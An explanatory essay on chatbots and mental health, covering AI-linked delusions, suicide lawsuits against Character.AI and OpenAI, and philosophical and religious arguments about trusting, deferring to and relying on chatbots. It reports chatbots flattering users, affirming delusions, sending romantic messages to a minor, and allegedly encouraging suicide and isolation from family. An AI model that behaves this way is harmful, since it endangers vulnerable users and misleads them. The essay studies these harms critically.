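A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Miles Klee, a Rolling Stone reporter, told KQED about a man who began using a chatbot to write messages to his wife and later asked it philosophical questions. He came to believe that he could save the universe and that people were spying on him, and his marriage ended.

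Psychiatrists generally don't count a religious belief as a delusion if other members of the person's religion or culture ordinarily share it. A churchgoer who believes God has forgiven her shares that belief with her church, whose members can tell her when she has misunderstood its teaching. A man who believes God has appointed him alone to save the world may have nobody who agrees with him except a chatbot.

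An idealised calculation shows how much that agreement could matter. If someone takes another person's agreement as evidence, the odds that his belief is true should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if it is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose a man starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that he is a prophet, and thinks a chatbot is twice as likely to agree if he is right as if he is wrong. Each time it agrees, he doubles the odds. After ten such replies they are 1,024 to 1,000, so he now thinks he is slightly more likely than not to be a prophet. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, he has learned nothing and the odds should still be 1 to 1,000. Even with a more discerning chatbot, he shouldn't count ten replies in one conversation as ten independent opinions.

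People who are becoming psychotic don't reason this tidily, and a delusion is more than a miscalculation. The example shows only how flattery can mislead even someone who weighs evidence sensibly, if he misjudges the source.

Long conversations make the problem worse because a language model bases each reply on the text so far. After two hundred messages about a prophecy, another in the same spirit becomes likely. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. A chatbot also doesn't get tired or worried, and it won't call the user's family.

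In 2025, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues published one of the first detailed clinical cases, *"You're Not Crazy"*. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged this belief and reassured her, "You're not crazy." She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication.

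She had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis. She became ill again three months later, after stopping the antipsychotic, resuming the stimulant and continuing to use chatbots heavily. The case makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed, and the logs are much better evidence than a patient's memory. But nobody can separate the chatbot's effect from those of the drugs, the lack of sleep and her grief.

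Case reports are even less able to show how often this happens. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, that would be 180,000 people. Many would probably discuss their new beliefs with it, and their families would later find alarming conversations even if ChatGPT had made nobody ill. People had delusions about radio and television too, and those cases didn't show that broadcasts cause psychosis. Unlike a broadcast, though, a chatbot can answer a person's questions about their delusion.

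Researchers could learn more by comparing the chatbot use of people in a first episode of psychosis with that of similar people who are well. They could also use dated chat logs to check whether the person or the chatbot introduced an idea, and whether the person's sleep and behaviour had already changed by then. A chatbot that deepens an existing delusion may still do serious harm, but preventing that harm requires different measures from preventing new illness. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a lawsuit by a man who already had bipolar disorder. He alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

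Reporters usually hear of these cases from frightened relatives and publish the most dramatic. KQED points out that social media filters the cases further, because people share videos of strangers who seem to be losing touch with reality. One woman attracted an enormous audience on TikTok with a video series about falling in love with her psychiatrist, and said in a live stream that chatbots called her "the Oracle". She has denied having delusions, and viewers cannot diagnose her from short clips.

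### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year at 14. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, they allege that characters sent the boy romantic messages and that one urged him to stay loyal by avoiding other women. They also allege that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, the system failed to activate meaningful safeguards and repeatedly returned to the subject, and that he died immediately after a character told him to "come home" to her.

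Garcia's claims included wrongful death, negligence and product liability. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) also criticised the use of memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, relying mainly on the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. In their motion, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, they noted that courts have often rejected attempts to hold media companies liable for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. They also argued that users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes.

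Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that most of the case could proceed. Legal Newsline reports that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech" because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU. She allowed claims against Google to continue and dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

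Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, stresses that Conway left the question of speech open in her ruling by adding the words "at this stage". Conway also didn't find that Character.AI had caused the boy's death, or even that the conversations had happened as Garcia described. A judge who considers a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy.

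The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the lawsuit but gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No court will rule on the claims in this case unless someone reopens it. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so a settlement is weak evidence about what caused a death.

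*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported the ban in October 2025. A year later, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows it to keep operating under court supervision, and began looking for a buyer. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company as citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

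### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. The Raines allege that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. They later amended the complaint to allege that the company had weakened its safeguards before he died.

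OpenAI expressed its condolences and published an account of where ChatGPT's safeguards fall short. In its formal answer that November, it denied causing his death. It argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, partly by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. The company also objected that the complaint quoted selected parts of his conversations without enough context.

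Both sides could be right about much of what they assert. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between, so the number of referrals doesn't settle whether it behaved safely. The user's earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle it either. They make it harder to show that he would have lived without ChatGPT, but safeguards matter most for users with such thoughts.

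OpenAI now faces 33 coordinated lawsuits in the same court, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). At the start of December 2026, a central question in the lawsuits was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, while someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that it is a product whose defects include design choices that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

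Tech Justice Law (2026) announced one of the newest of these lawsuits in October. It concerns Mathias Habib, a religious 15-year-old in Lebanon whose conversations with ChatGPT began with questions about faith and philosophy. His family alleges that after he mentioned reading about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas he hadn't asked about and romanticised death. He died by suicide in April 2026. His father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. That count proves little, because any long discussion of ancient ethics would contain those words. The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT continued the conversation after he asked whether he should kill himself, and it should be possible to check this in the full logs.

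Lawsuits are also a selective sample. Lawyers look for severe harm, surviving records and a defendant able to pay, and a complaint presents the most damaging passages from what may be thousands of messages. People who believe a chatbot saved their life have no reason to sue. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford found that 3 percent credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Those accounts deserve the same scrutiny as the lawsuits, since suicidal thoughts often pass and nobody knows what would have happened without Replika.

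## Whether a system that cannot answer for its advice can be trusted

The families in these lawsuits sued companies, because nobody can sue a chatbot. The same fact lies behind a philosophical argument against trusting chatbots at all:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also to regard them as answerable if they let you down.
2. Someone is answerable only if others can fairly blame them, and if they can explain themselves, apologise and make amends.
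3. Nobody can fairly blame a chatbot, and a chatbot can't apologise or make amends.
4. So a person who trusts a chatbot is mistaken about what it is.
5. Relying on it may still be reasonable, if there is good evidence that it does the job.

Suppose an unhappy husband leaves his wife on a chatbot's advice, regrets it and writes back that the advice was terrible. The chatbot will probably apologize and say it should have asked about her side. If he then writes that the advice was right after all, it may agree with that too. An apology that depends on what he says is no evidence of whether the advice was bad, and it usually doesn't change the answer the next person gets.

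### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), pointed out that people can keep relying on others they no longer trust. If someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may have no choice but to keep shopping there and rely on the poisoner's fear of new security guards. They may also rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit, but they trust him only if they count on him to want them unharmed.

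For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will. Someone who trusts leaves the other person able to harm them and expects that they won't. Her best-known example of mere reliance is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that later philosophers mostly forgot the second half of Baier's remark that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". A friend who forgets to ring the widow, for example, lets her down without betraying her.

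Good will isn't the same as answerability, and many philosophers now think Baier was wrong to make good will essential to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the main objections. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel any good will towards them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Later accounts instead require a person who responds to being counted on, or who has made a commitment. The first step of the argument above is closer to these accounts than to Baier's. But all of them, including Baier's, require someone who can care, respond or commit, so the revisions don't obviously strengthen the case for trusting a chatbot.

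Baier also asks what one person trusts another with. Someone who confides her troubles to a friend trusts the friend to listen with some sympathy and keep them private, but usually not to fix them. When the widow writes to the chatbot about her husband at three in the morning, she too shares knowledge of her private life. The company stores that knowledge and decides who may read it, so part of her apparent trust in the chatbot is trust in the company.

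Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applied this distinction to AI two years before ChatGPT appeared. An expert group set up by the European Commission had proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan objected by testing AI against three accounts of trust:

| Account | What the trusting person counts on | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
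| Rational | A sound prediction that the other will perform | It qualifies, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | Good will from someone moved by the thought that others are counting on them | It fails, because it feels nothing |
| Normative | A commitment to do what one ought, for which others can hold one responsible | It fails, because it can't bear responsibility |

To show why trust requires more than prediction, Ryan borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. The women can predict his behaviour, but he isn't trustworthy. Similarly, fear of lawsuits may lead technology companies to make chatbots much safer, and users can rely on that fear without believing that the companies care about them.

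People can also trust someone before they have evidence that he deserves it. Parents may leave a teenager in charge of the house, half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will make him more responsible. But the widow could rely on a chatbot every night for a year without making it any more conscientious.

Ryan's claim about feeling is weaker than the claim about responsibility, because he asserts it more than he shows it and was writing about systems built for narrow tasks. The claim about responsibility doesn't depend on it. Whoever gives advice can answer for it later only if they still exist and have something at stake in having given it. By the time the husband has reason to complain, the company may have replaced the model that advised him.

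Some philosophers allow that machines could be trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and who counted firms and government bodies as agents. Some AI systems now pursue long tasks with little supervision, which makes it harder than it was then to deny that they are agents of a sort. But an agent isn't always answerable for its advice. A four-year-old is an agent, but nobody would hold her answerable for telling her father to leave her mother.

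### Trusting a rope

Climbers say they trust a rope, though it has no will. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen takes this way of speaking seriously. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without questioning its reliability. People trust the ground this way until an earthquake, when they feel something much sharper than disappointment. Nguyen thinks this is because we make such things part of how we think and act, so their failure resembles the failure of our own hands or memory. He offers this as one form of trust alongside trust in people, and doesn't suggest that anyone should blame a rope for failing.

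If Nguyen is right, the first step of the argument doesn't hold for all trust, and the widow could trust a chatbot without making any mistake about what it is. I can't see a good way around this except to restrict the argument to the kind of trust people place in one another.

This account gives less support for trusting chatbots than it first appears to, because trust in this sense means no longer checking. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) describes such trust as a set of open pipelines into the mind, "enormously efficient – and dangerous". A climber can stop thinking about her rope because she inspected it beforehand and because a rope has no bias towards its user. But it is unwise to stop questioning a chatbot during a quarrel if it tends to side with the user.

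Nguyen quotes a manual that warns trail runners never to trust stiles and wooden bridges. A runner still has to cross them, but she slows down and watches her feet. The husband could use a chatbot's advice the same way, relying on it for ideas but testing each one.

Another philosopher, Sanford Goldberg, has suggested that anger at a failed device is really directed at its makers. Nguyen replies that a climber with an old rope needs to know what has happened to that particular rope, which the climber can't learn from the manufacturer's intentions. Long conversations with chatbots are similar, because a model that gave sensible answers in the company's tests may give different ones after two hundred messages about a prophecy.

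*Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) describes a more basic trust in our senses and surroundings, which comes before we can justify any belief. Nobody can check everything, so everyone has to begin by trusting something. A chatbot isn't normally trusted in this way, because the husband can doubt its advice while relying on his memory, his friends and what his wife tells him. If he stops talking to anyone else, the chatbot comes closer to being what he checks everything else against.

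Researchers who study how people use machines generally work with a less demanding notion of trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that they treat trust as an attitude under uncertainty and reliance as a behaviour, and neither requires anyone to be answerable. The 30 percent of Americans who told Barna that AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's probably meant trust in a similar sense, so their answer doesn't show that they have mistaken software for a person.

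Human advisers are often less answerable than the argument implies. An advice columnist rarely learns what became of the people who wrote in, and an anonymous commenter on Reddit can log off. Someone who would otherwise have asked an online forum therefore gives up little answerability by asking a chatbot, though the widow gives up much more if the alternative is her sister.

### Who answers when the advice does harm

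People blame whoever had control over what went wrong. If a man burns down his house with a candle, they blame him, but if the candle explodes, they blame the manufacturer. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn can leave nobody with that control.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. Neither the building's staff nor the manufacturer set it to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the system had altered its own settings since installation. Learning by trial and error also makes some errors unavoidable. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what the lift did, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept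 a gap in responsibility.

Nobody at a chatbot company wrote the sentence telling the husband that he has given enough, and nobody could have predicted it. But the company has more control over its chatbot than the lift's manufacturer has over the lift. Most chatbots' underlying models don't learn from each conversation. The company also chooses the training signals, runs the tests and can withdraw a version, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

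Ryan replies to Matthias that companies can't give up responsibility just because their creations behave unexpectedly. He argues that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash on the grounds that the car had made its own decision. If responsibility makes companies more cautious, he sees that as a benefit. The added caution is a good reason for the law to make companies pay, but it doesn't show that they deserve blame for something they couldn't foresee.

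A better reply is that companies can foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing each case. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in a quarter of the conversations it studied in which people sought guidance about relationships. A company with such a figure can know that some people will act on flattering advice, even if it can't know which husband its chatbot will mislead, and it chose to offer the product anyway. That choice may have been right if many more people benefit, but the company is still answerable for it.

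Compensation is the easiest part of the gap to fill. Courts can order a company to pay, and Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. A company can also correct the fault for future users, but it can't explain the advice as a friend could. A friend who told the husband to leave could describe what she had been thinking, find out how it ended and admit that she had always disliked his wife. The company can explain how it trained the model, but nobody there has ever thought about his marriage.

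Much bad advice also does harm too small or too private for a lawsuit, such as a needless quarrel or a visit somebody didn't make. The company is responsible for these harms in principle, but that responsibility is almost never enforced.

Ryan sensibly argues that eBay buyers rely on the website to work but trust the company and the people in it to run a fair marketplace. Similarly, the widow could rely on a chatbot and decide separately whether its maker deserves her trust.

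### Adopting a verdict or using a conversation to think

The husband is still answerable to his wife, whatever the company owes him. If she asks why he is leaving and he says that a chatbot told him he had given enough, she has no one to argue with, because neither he nor the chatbot can defend that verdict.

Philosophers debated a version of this problem before ChatGPT existed. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps answers questions about routes. Most people see nothing wrong with letting a phone direct them to a restaurant, but many feel uneasy about letting one decide whether eating meat is wrong. Howell tried to explain this unease, assuming that moral questions have true answers and that some people reliably know them.

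He defines deference as holding a belief because someone else holds it. A person who comes to see the reasons for herself isn't deferring, even if an adviser prompted her belief, because she now holds it for those reasons. One test of deference is whether a husband who consulted a chatbot would still have grounds for his belief if it took the opposite view tomorrow. The husband would if he had used the conversation to think, but not if he had merely adopted the chatbot's view.

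A weakness of the test is that a chatbot can supply reasons for either side, as ChatGPT did in the trolley experiments. The husband may be able to recite six reasons for leaving that all come from his own account of the marriage. To think with a chatbot, he therefore has to make some effort to find what would count against him, such as asking it to describe the four years as his wife might.

Experiments seldom separate being convinced by a model's reasons from deferring to the model. Landes, Francis and Everett draw this distinction in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, where they say that being convinced can help a person grow morally, while deferring can prevent or reverse that growth. In their first study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found language models equally persuasive on everyday dilemmas.

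Howell also thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. If the churchgoer asks a chatbot what her church teaches about repentance, she defers only on a matter of fact, which seems harmless if the answer is accurate. She might instead ask how values she already holds apply to her case. Howell gives the example of a person who believes in both honesty and honouring his parents, and asks a priest whether to lie when they ask if they were good parents. The priest works as a sort of calculator for the person's own values. It would be most troubling if she adopted a new value simply because the chatbot had endorsed it.

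Howell argues that the trouble with moral deference goes beyond the difficulty of identifying moral experts. Checking an adviser's record requires already knowing which answers were right, but a person can test an adviser on questions she judges well and then defer on others, and people defer to scientists whose records they can't assess. Howell also imagines someone who has forgotten all his values and learns that he used to think abortion wrong. It would be odd for him simply to take the belief up again, even though he has no special reason to doubt his former self. If Howell is right, deferring to a chatbot on moral questions would still be troubling even if the chatbot were perfectly reliable.

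A common view is that correct advice can still leave a person without moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses this as one of several explanations. Sliwa describes the standard example, in which Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat, realises that eating it raises moral questions and accepts a friend's verdict instead of thinking further. She may end up with a true belief but no idea how to apply it to leather shoes.

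Another worry is that a person who acts only because someone told her to isn't acting from duty. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* traces this worry to Kant. For example, if the husband apologises because a chatbot advised him to, in words it drafted, his wife may reasonably wonder whether he is sorry.

These are reasons to want more than a verdict, but they don't make it wrong to accept one. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues that relying on moral testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony isn't a way to understand more. Howell agrees that some people should defer, including young children and people facing an emergency. If a furious man asks a chatbot whether to send a cruel message and it tells him to wait until morning, he should wait, even if he only works out why later.

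The case for deferring to advice is strongest when following the advice is easy to reverse and delay would do harm. It is much weaker for a decision like ending a marriage, which is hard to reverse and can usually wait.

### Consolation from something that doesn't care

Consolation needs separate treatment from advice because it may not contain any judgment. When a chatbot asks a widow how her husband took his tea, for example, it offers hardly any claim or recommendation that someone would have to answer for.

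Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long criticised machines that offer what she calls "pretend empathy". In her 2012 TED talk, *Connected, but alone?*, she described an older woman talking to a robot shaped like a baby seal about the loss of her child. The robot seemed to follow the conversation, and it comforted her. Turkle was dismayed because the woman was trying to make sense of her life with a machine that had no experience of life. She also fears that people who get used to companions without needs or vulnerabilities will come to expect less from each other.

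However, many things that cannot care about people still console them. A widow may find comfort in a novel whose author died a century before she was born, or in music she and her husband used to play, and people have written about their grief in diaries for centuries. If this comfort is genuine, a chatbot's lack of feeling can't by itself make its comfort false.

Turkle's defenders can answer that a diary doesn't express sympathy, while a novelist may have known grief and a composer meant something by the music. When a chatbot prints "I'm so sorry for your loss," they can argue, no person is expressing that sympathy.

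This seems right about some replies and not others. The chatbot claims no feeling when it asks about the tea or remarks that many people keep putting out a second cup for months. Such replies can console for the same reasons a good book can. A companion character that says it has missed her all day is different, because the comfort depends on a claim that is, as far as anyone can tell, untrue, though she may know it is fiction and enjoy it as fiction. In the experiments, an AI label made the same words less comforting, which suggests that many people care whether somebody means them. This gives developers a reason not to fake feelings.

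Turkle's second fear doesn't depend on deception. The widow could know that the chatbot feels nothing and still find her sister's clumsy sympathy harder to put up with. Diaries and novels can't answer, so they don't compete with a sister in quite this way.

Forgiveness is a harder case for the chatbot because "I forgive you" only counts if the right person says it. The churchgoer's father could have forgiven her for staying away, and in Catholic teaching a priest can pronounce absolution. A chatbot could say the same words tactfully, but she would still not be forgiven.

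### Religious and secular positions

Pope Leo XIV, in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, a message dated 24 January 2026, warned against "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI as an all-knowing "friend" and an "oracle" of all advice. That is almost exactly the attitude Nguyen calls trust. The Pope worried mainly that people would give up the effort to think for themselves. He also wrote that chatbots can become "hidden architects of our emotional states" because they are excessively "affectionate" and always available, and he called for regulation to protect people from forming emotional attachments to them.

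*Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) that Pope Leo XIV issued in May, states that AI systems have no experiences or bodies, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from within what love or responsibility mean. It says they have no moral conscience, because they neither judge good and evil nor bear responsibility for consequences. It grants, however, that simulated advice, empathy and friendship can be "genuinely helpful". The Pope worries less that people will mistake a chatbot for a person than that they may lose "the very desire to form genuine human connections".

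Researchers can test that last claim. The 28-day ChatGPT trial mildly supports it, since fewer people wanted to confide in a human after a month of personal conversations, though most still did.

The claim about inner experience is harder to assess. A paragraph earlier, the Pope accepts that even developers have a limited understanding of how these systems work, so his certainty that they feel nothing must come from his view of what a person is. Many secular scientists would agree that the systems feel nothing, though some think the question is open. The Pope's practical demands don't depend on this claim. He wants responsibility defined at every stage, from those who design a system to those who rely on it for concrete decisions, so that people can always identify who must justify a decision and remedy any harm. Matthias thought such a person might not exist, and the Pope in effect replies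 that people allow this gap in responsibility to open and can close it.

He also objects to leaving the moral training of AI to its makers. Even a well-behaved system would spread the ethical outlook of a few companies unless the public could discuss and challenge that outlook. This matters for personal advice because a popular chatbot with odd views about divorce may influence millions of marriages, far beyond the one congregation a pastor with the same views would reach.

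Islam has long held people responsible for the religious advice they give. A Muslim may ask a mufti, a qualified scholar, for a fatwa, an opinion on a question of religious law. According to a saying attributed to Muhammad in the collection of Abu Dawud, when someone receives a ruling given without knowledge, the sin falls on whoever gave it. Scholars also judge such sayings partly by the chain of named people who handed them down. A chatbot's ruling has no such chain, and it isn't clear who would bear the sin. This is a reason not to treat a chatbot as a mufti, but a much weaker reason not to use it to find what named scholars have written.

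Secular critics reach similar conclusions. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that moral claims must be justified in open discussion among the people they affect. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots aren't proper participants in such discussion, because they adapt to what the user types without reflecting on or revising their own norms. A simpler problem with the husband's conversation, on Habermas's view, is that his wife takes no part in it.

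*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026) argues that using a chatbot can violate a person's self-respect, because chatbots imitate human language but lack the capacities that mutual respect requires, and people come to treat them as they would treat one another. Some users do feel ashamed of confiding in a chatbot. But people also talk to dogs, cars and gravestones, and it would be harsh to tell a widow that she had violated her self-respect by talking to her husband's gravestone.

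Religious defenders of the technology tend to see the machine as passing on something that originated elsewhere. In 2019 Kodaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, introduced Mindar, a robot that delivers a prepared sermon. Tensho Goto, a senior monk there, told the news agency AFP that Buddhism is about following the Buddha's path rather than believing in a god, so it doesn't matter whether a machine, a piece of scrap metal or a tree represents it. The Kalama Sutta, an early Buddhist text, offers support for this view. In it, the Buddha advises villagers not to accept a teaching merely because of who taught it, and to consider whether it leads to harm or benefit. If listeners must test the teaching anyway, it is less of a problem that its source can't answer for it. The Buddhist chaplain who objected that spiritual experiences with AI leave out other people had a different concern, so both could be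 right.

Among Catholics, Matthew Harvey Sanders has defended Magisterium AI, a chatbot his company built to answer from Church documents, as a way into those documents and not a substitute for a priest. It cites its sources, so the churchgoer could read what her church teaches about repentance and discuss it with someone who knows her, but this defence depends on her opening the sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites some research in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, and other research in which citations made people trust an answer more even when the sources gave it little support.

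## Criteria for telling support from overreliance

People can reasonably rely on something that can't be held responsible for its advice, so the argument about trust doesn't settle when reliance is harmful. Someone still has to judge, for example, whether a widow's nightly conversations with a chatbot are helping her or holding her back.

Researchers have a fairly clear threshold for overreliance on software that gives right or wrong answers. A doctor overrelies on a program if she accepts its misreading of a scan. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that emotional support has no such threshold. (This Nguyen is not the philosopher who wrote about ropes.) For example, when a chatbot asks the widow how her husband took his tea, there is no error for her to accept.

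Researchers, companies and lawmakers have therefore looked for other signs. They consider how much someone uses a chatbot, whether she has symptoms like those of addiction, whether the chatbot reduces her contact with other people, whether it replaces her judgement, and whether she would approve of her own reliance if she thought it over.

### Amount of use

Time spent is the easiest of these criteria to measure, since a company can count minutes without reading the conversations. But it reveals little about why someone is using the chatbot. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people with similar amounts of use can be seeking casual enjoyment, getting some extra reassurance or relying on the chatbot as a central way to manage their feelings. Heavy use can also be a single event, as it might be for a widow who writes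 for four hours on the night of the funeral and never again.

How often people use a chatbot may be a better sign of dependence than how long each session lasts. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who agreed that they felt dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day and said their use had increased a lot. The others typically used one several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the groups.

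That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers reported only differences larger than 0.7 standard deviations. The link with frequency is also partly a matter of definition, because participants described dependence as turning to a chatbot habitually and for everything.

### Symptoms borrowed from addiction

Many questionnaires adapt the symptoms of a recognised disorder. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, whose 11 items follow the diagnostic criteria for internet gaming disorder. They cover areas such as preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control, conflict with other parts of life, tolerance (needing more to get the same effect) and mood modification (using something to change how one feels). According to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Shen and colleagues similarly compared Reddit posts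 with six components of behavioural addiction in their study of self-described addicts.

Some of these addiction symptoms don't apply well to chatbot use. Consolation is meant to change a person's mood, so a widow who feels calmer after writing to a chatbot already shows one symptom, mood modification. Withdrawal is also ambiguous. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, discusses a feeling of "incompleteness" when people can't reach an AI system, which some researchers take as evidence of a deep emotional bond. But an accountant whose chatbot fails on the day of a deadline may also feel that something is missing. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that measures built on addiction symptoms may confuse emotional dependence with this kind of practical dependence.

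Milton and colleagues found that the symptoms also fit poorly with how young people see themselves. Even the 74 who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the same as everyone else's. Their median for "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4, compared with 1 for the others.

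The researchers conclude that the scales miss what dependence is like for these users, who worried about losing skills and confidence. But people may instead be using "dependent" loosely, as they might about coffee, and the scales may be correct in showing no clinical problem. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. Its evidence on emotional reliance is also indirect, because only five of the 74 used chatbots for reasons related to companionship. However, one of the others described needing to talk to a chatbot to feel better whenever they felt a strong emotion such as anxiety.

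Specialists disagree about whether to describe chatbot use as an addiction. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. The second paper is a viewpoint article that draws on early clinical observations, so its proposal is more a hypothesis than a finding.

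A 2026 review in Addictive Behaviors Reports found that the 12 studies it examined do not establish true attachment or addiction, both of which have strict criteria. *Human-AI attachment* explains that, in the strict sense psychologists use for human relationships, an attachment figure is a safe haven in distress and a secure base from which to explore the world. A person attached to a chatbot would seek it out when upset, consistently find comfort or safety in it, and show significant distress when separated from it. Being fond of a chatbot or writing to it often does not by itself amount to attachment.

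To establish addiction, researchers would need to show that people kept returning despite serious harm and had lost control over their use. A questionnaire filled in at one sitting can hardly show either. The people who repeatedly deleted and reinstalled an app come closer to meeting these criteria, though no clinician assessed them. The review's finding is therefore about the evidence and doesn't settle whether some people are addicted.

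The wider literature isn't much stronger. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) rated the strength of evidence in 22 empirical studies of chatbot use and dependence, placing 16 in the lower category, six in the moderate one, and none above that. Yan selected and rated the studies alone, so another reader might have rated them differently.

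### What the questionnaires measure

Two newer questionnaires move away from the language of addiction. One of them, LLM-D12, has 12 statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Yankouskaya and colleagues began with 26 statements and tested them on 526 people in the UK. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements people tend to answer alike, on one half of the sample and checked the groups in the other half. This produced two groups of six statements.

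One, instrumental dependency, concerns decisions and thinking. The other, relationship dependency, concerns treating the chatbot as a companion. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) gives examples of both:

- "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" (instrumental)
- "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" (instrumental)
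- "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" (relationship)
- "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others" (relationship)

The instrumental and relationship scores should stay separate. A programmer who strongly agrees with every instrumental statement and strongly disagrees with every relationship statement scores 36 + 6 = 42 in total. A widow who gives the opposite answers also scores 42, though their situations are very different. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) found the same two groups of statements in Spanish, but some relationship statements worked less consistently across languages.

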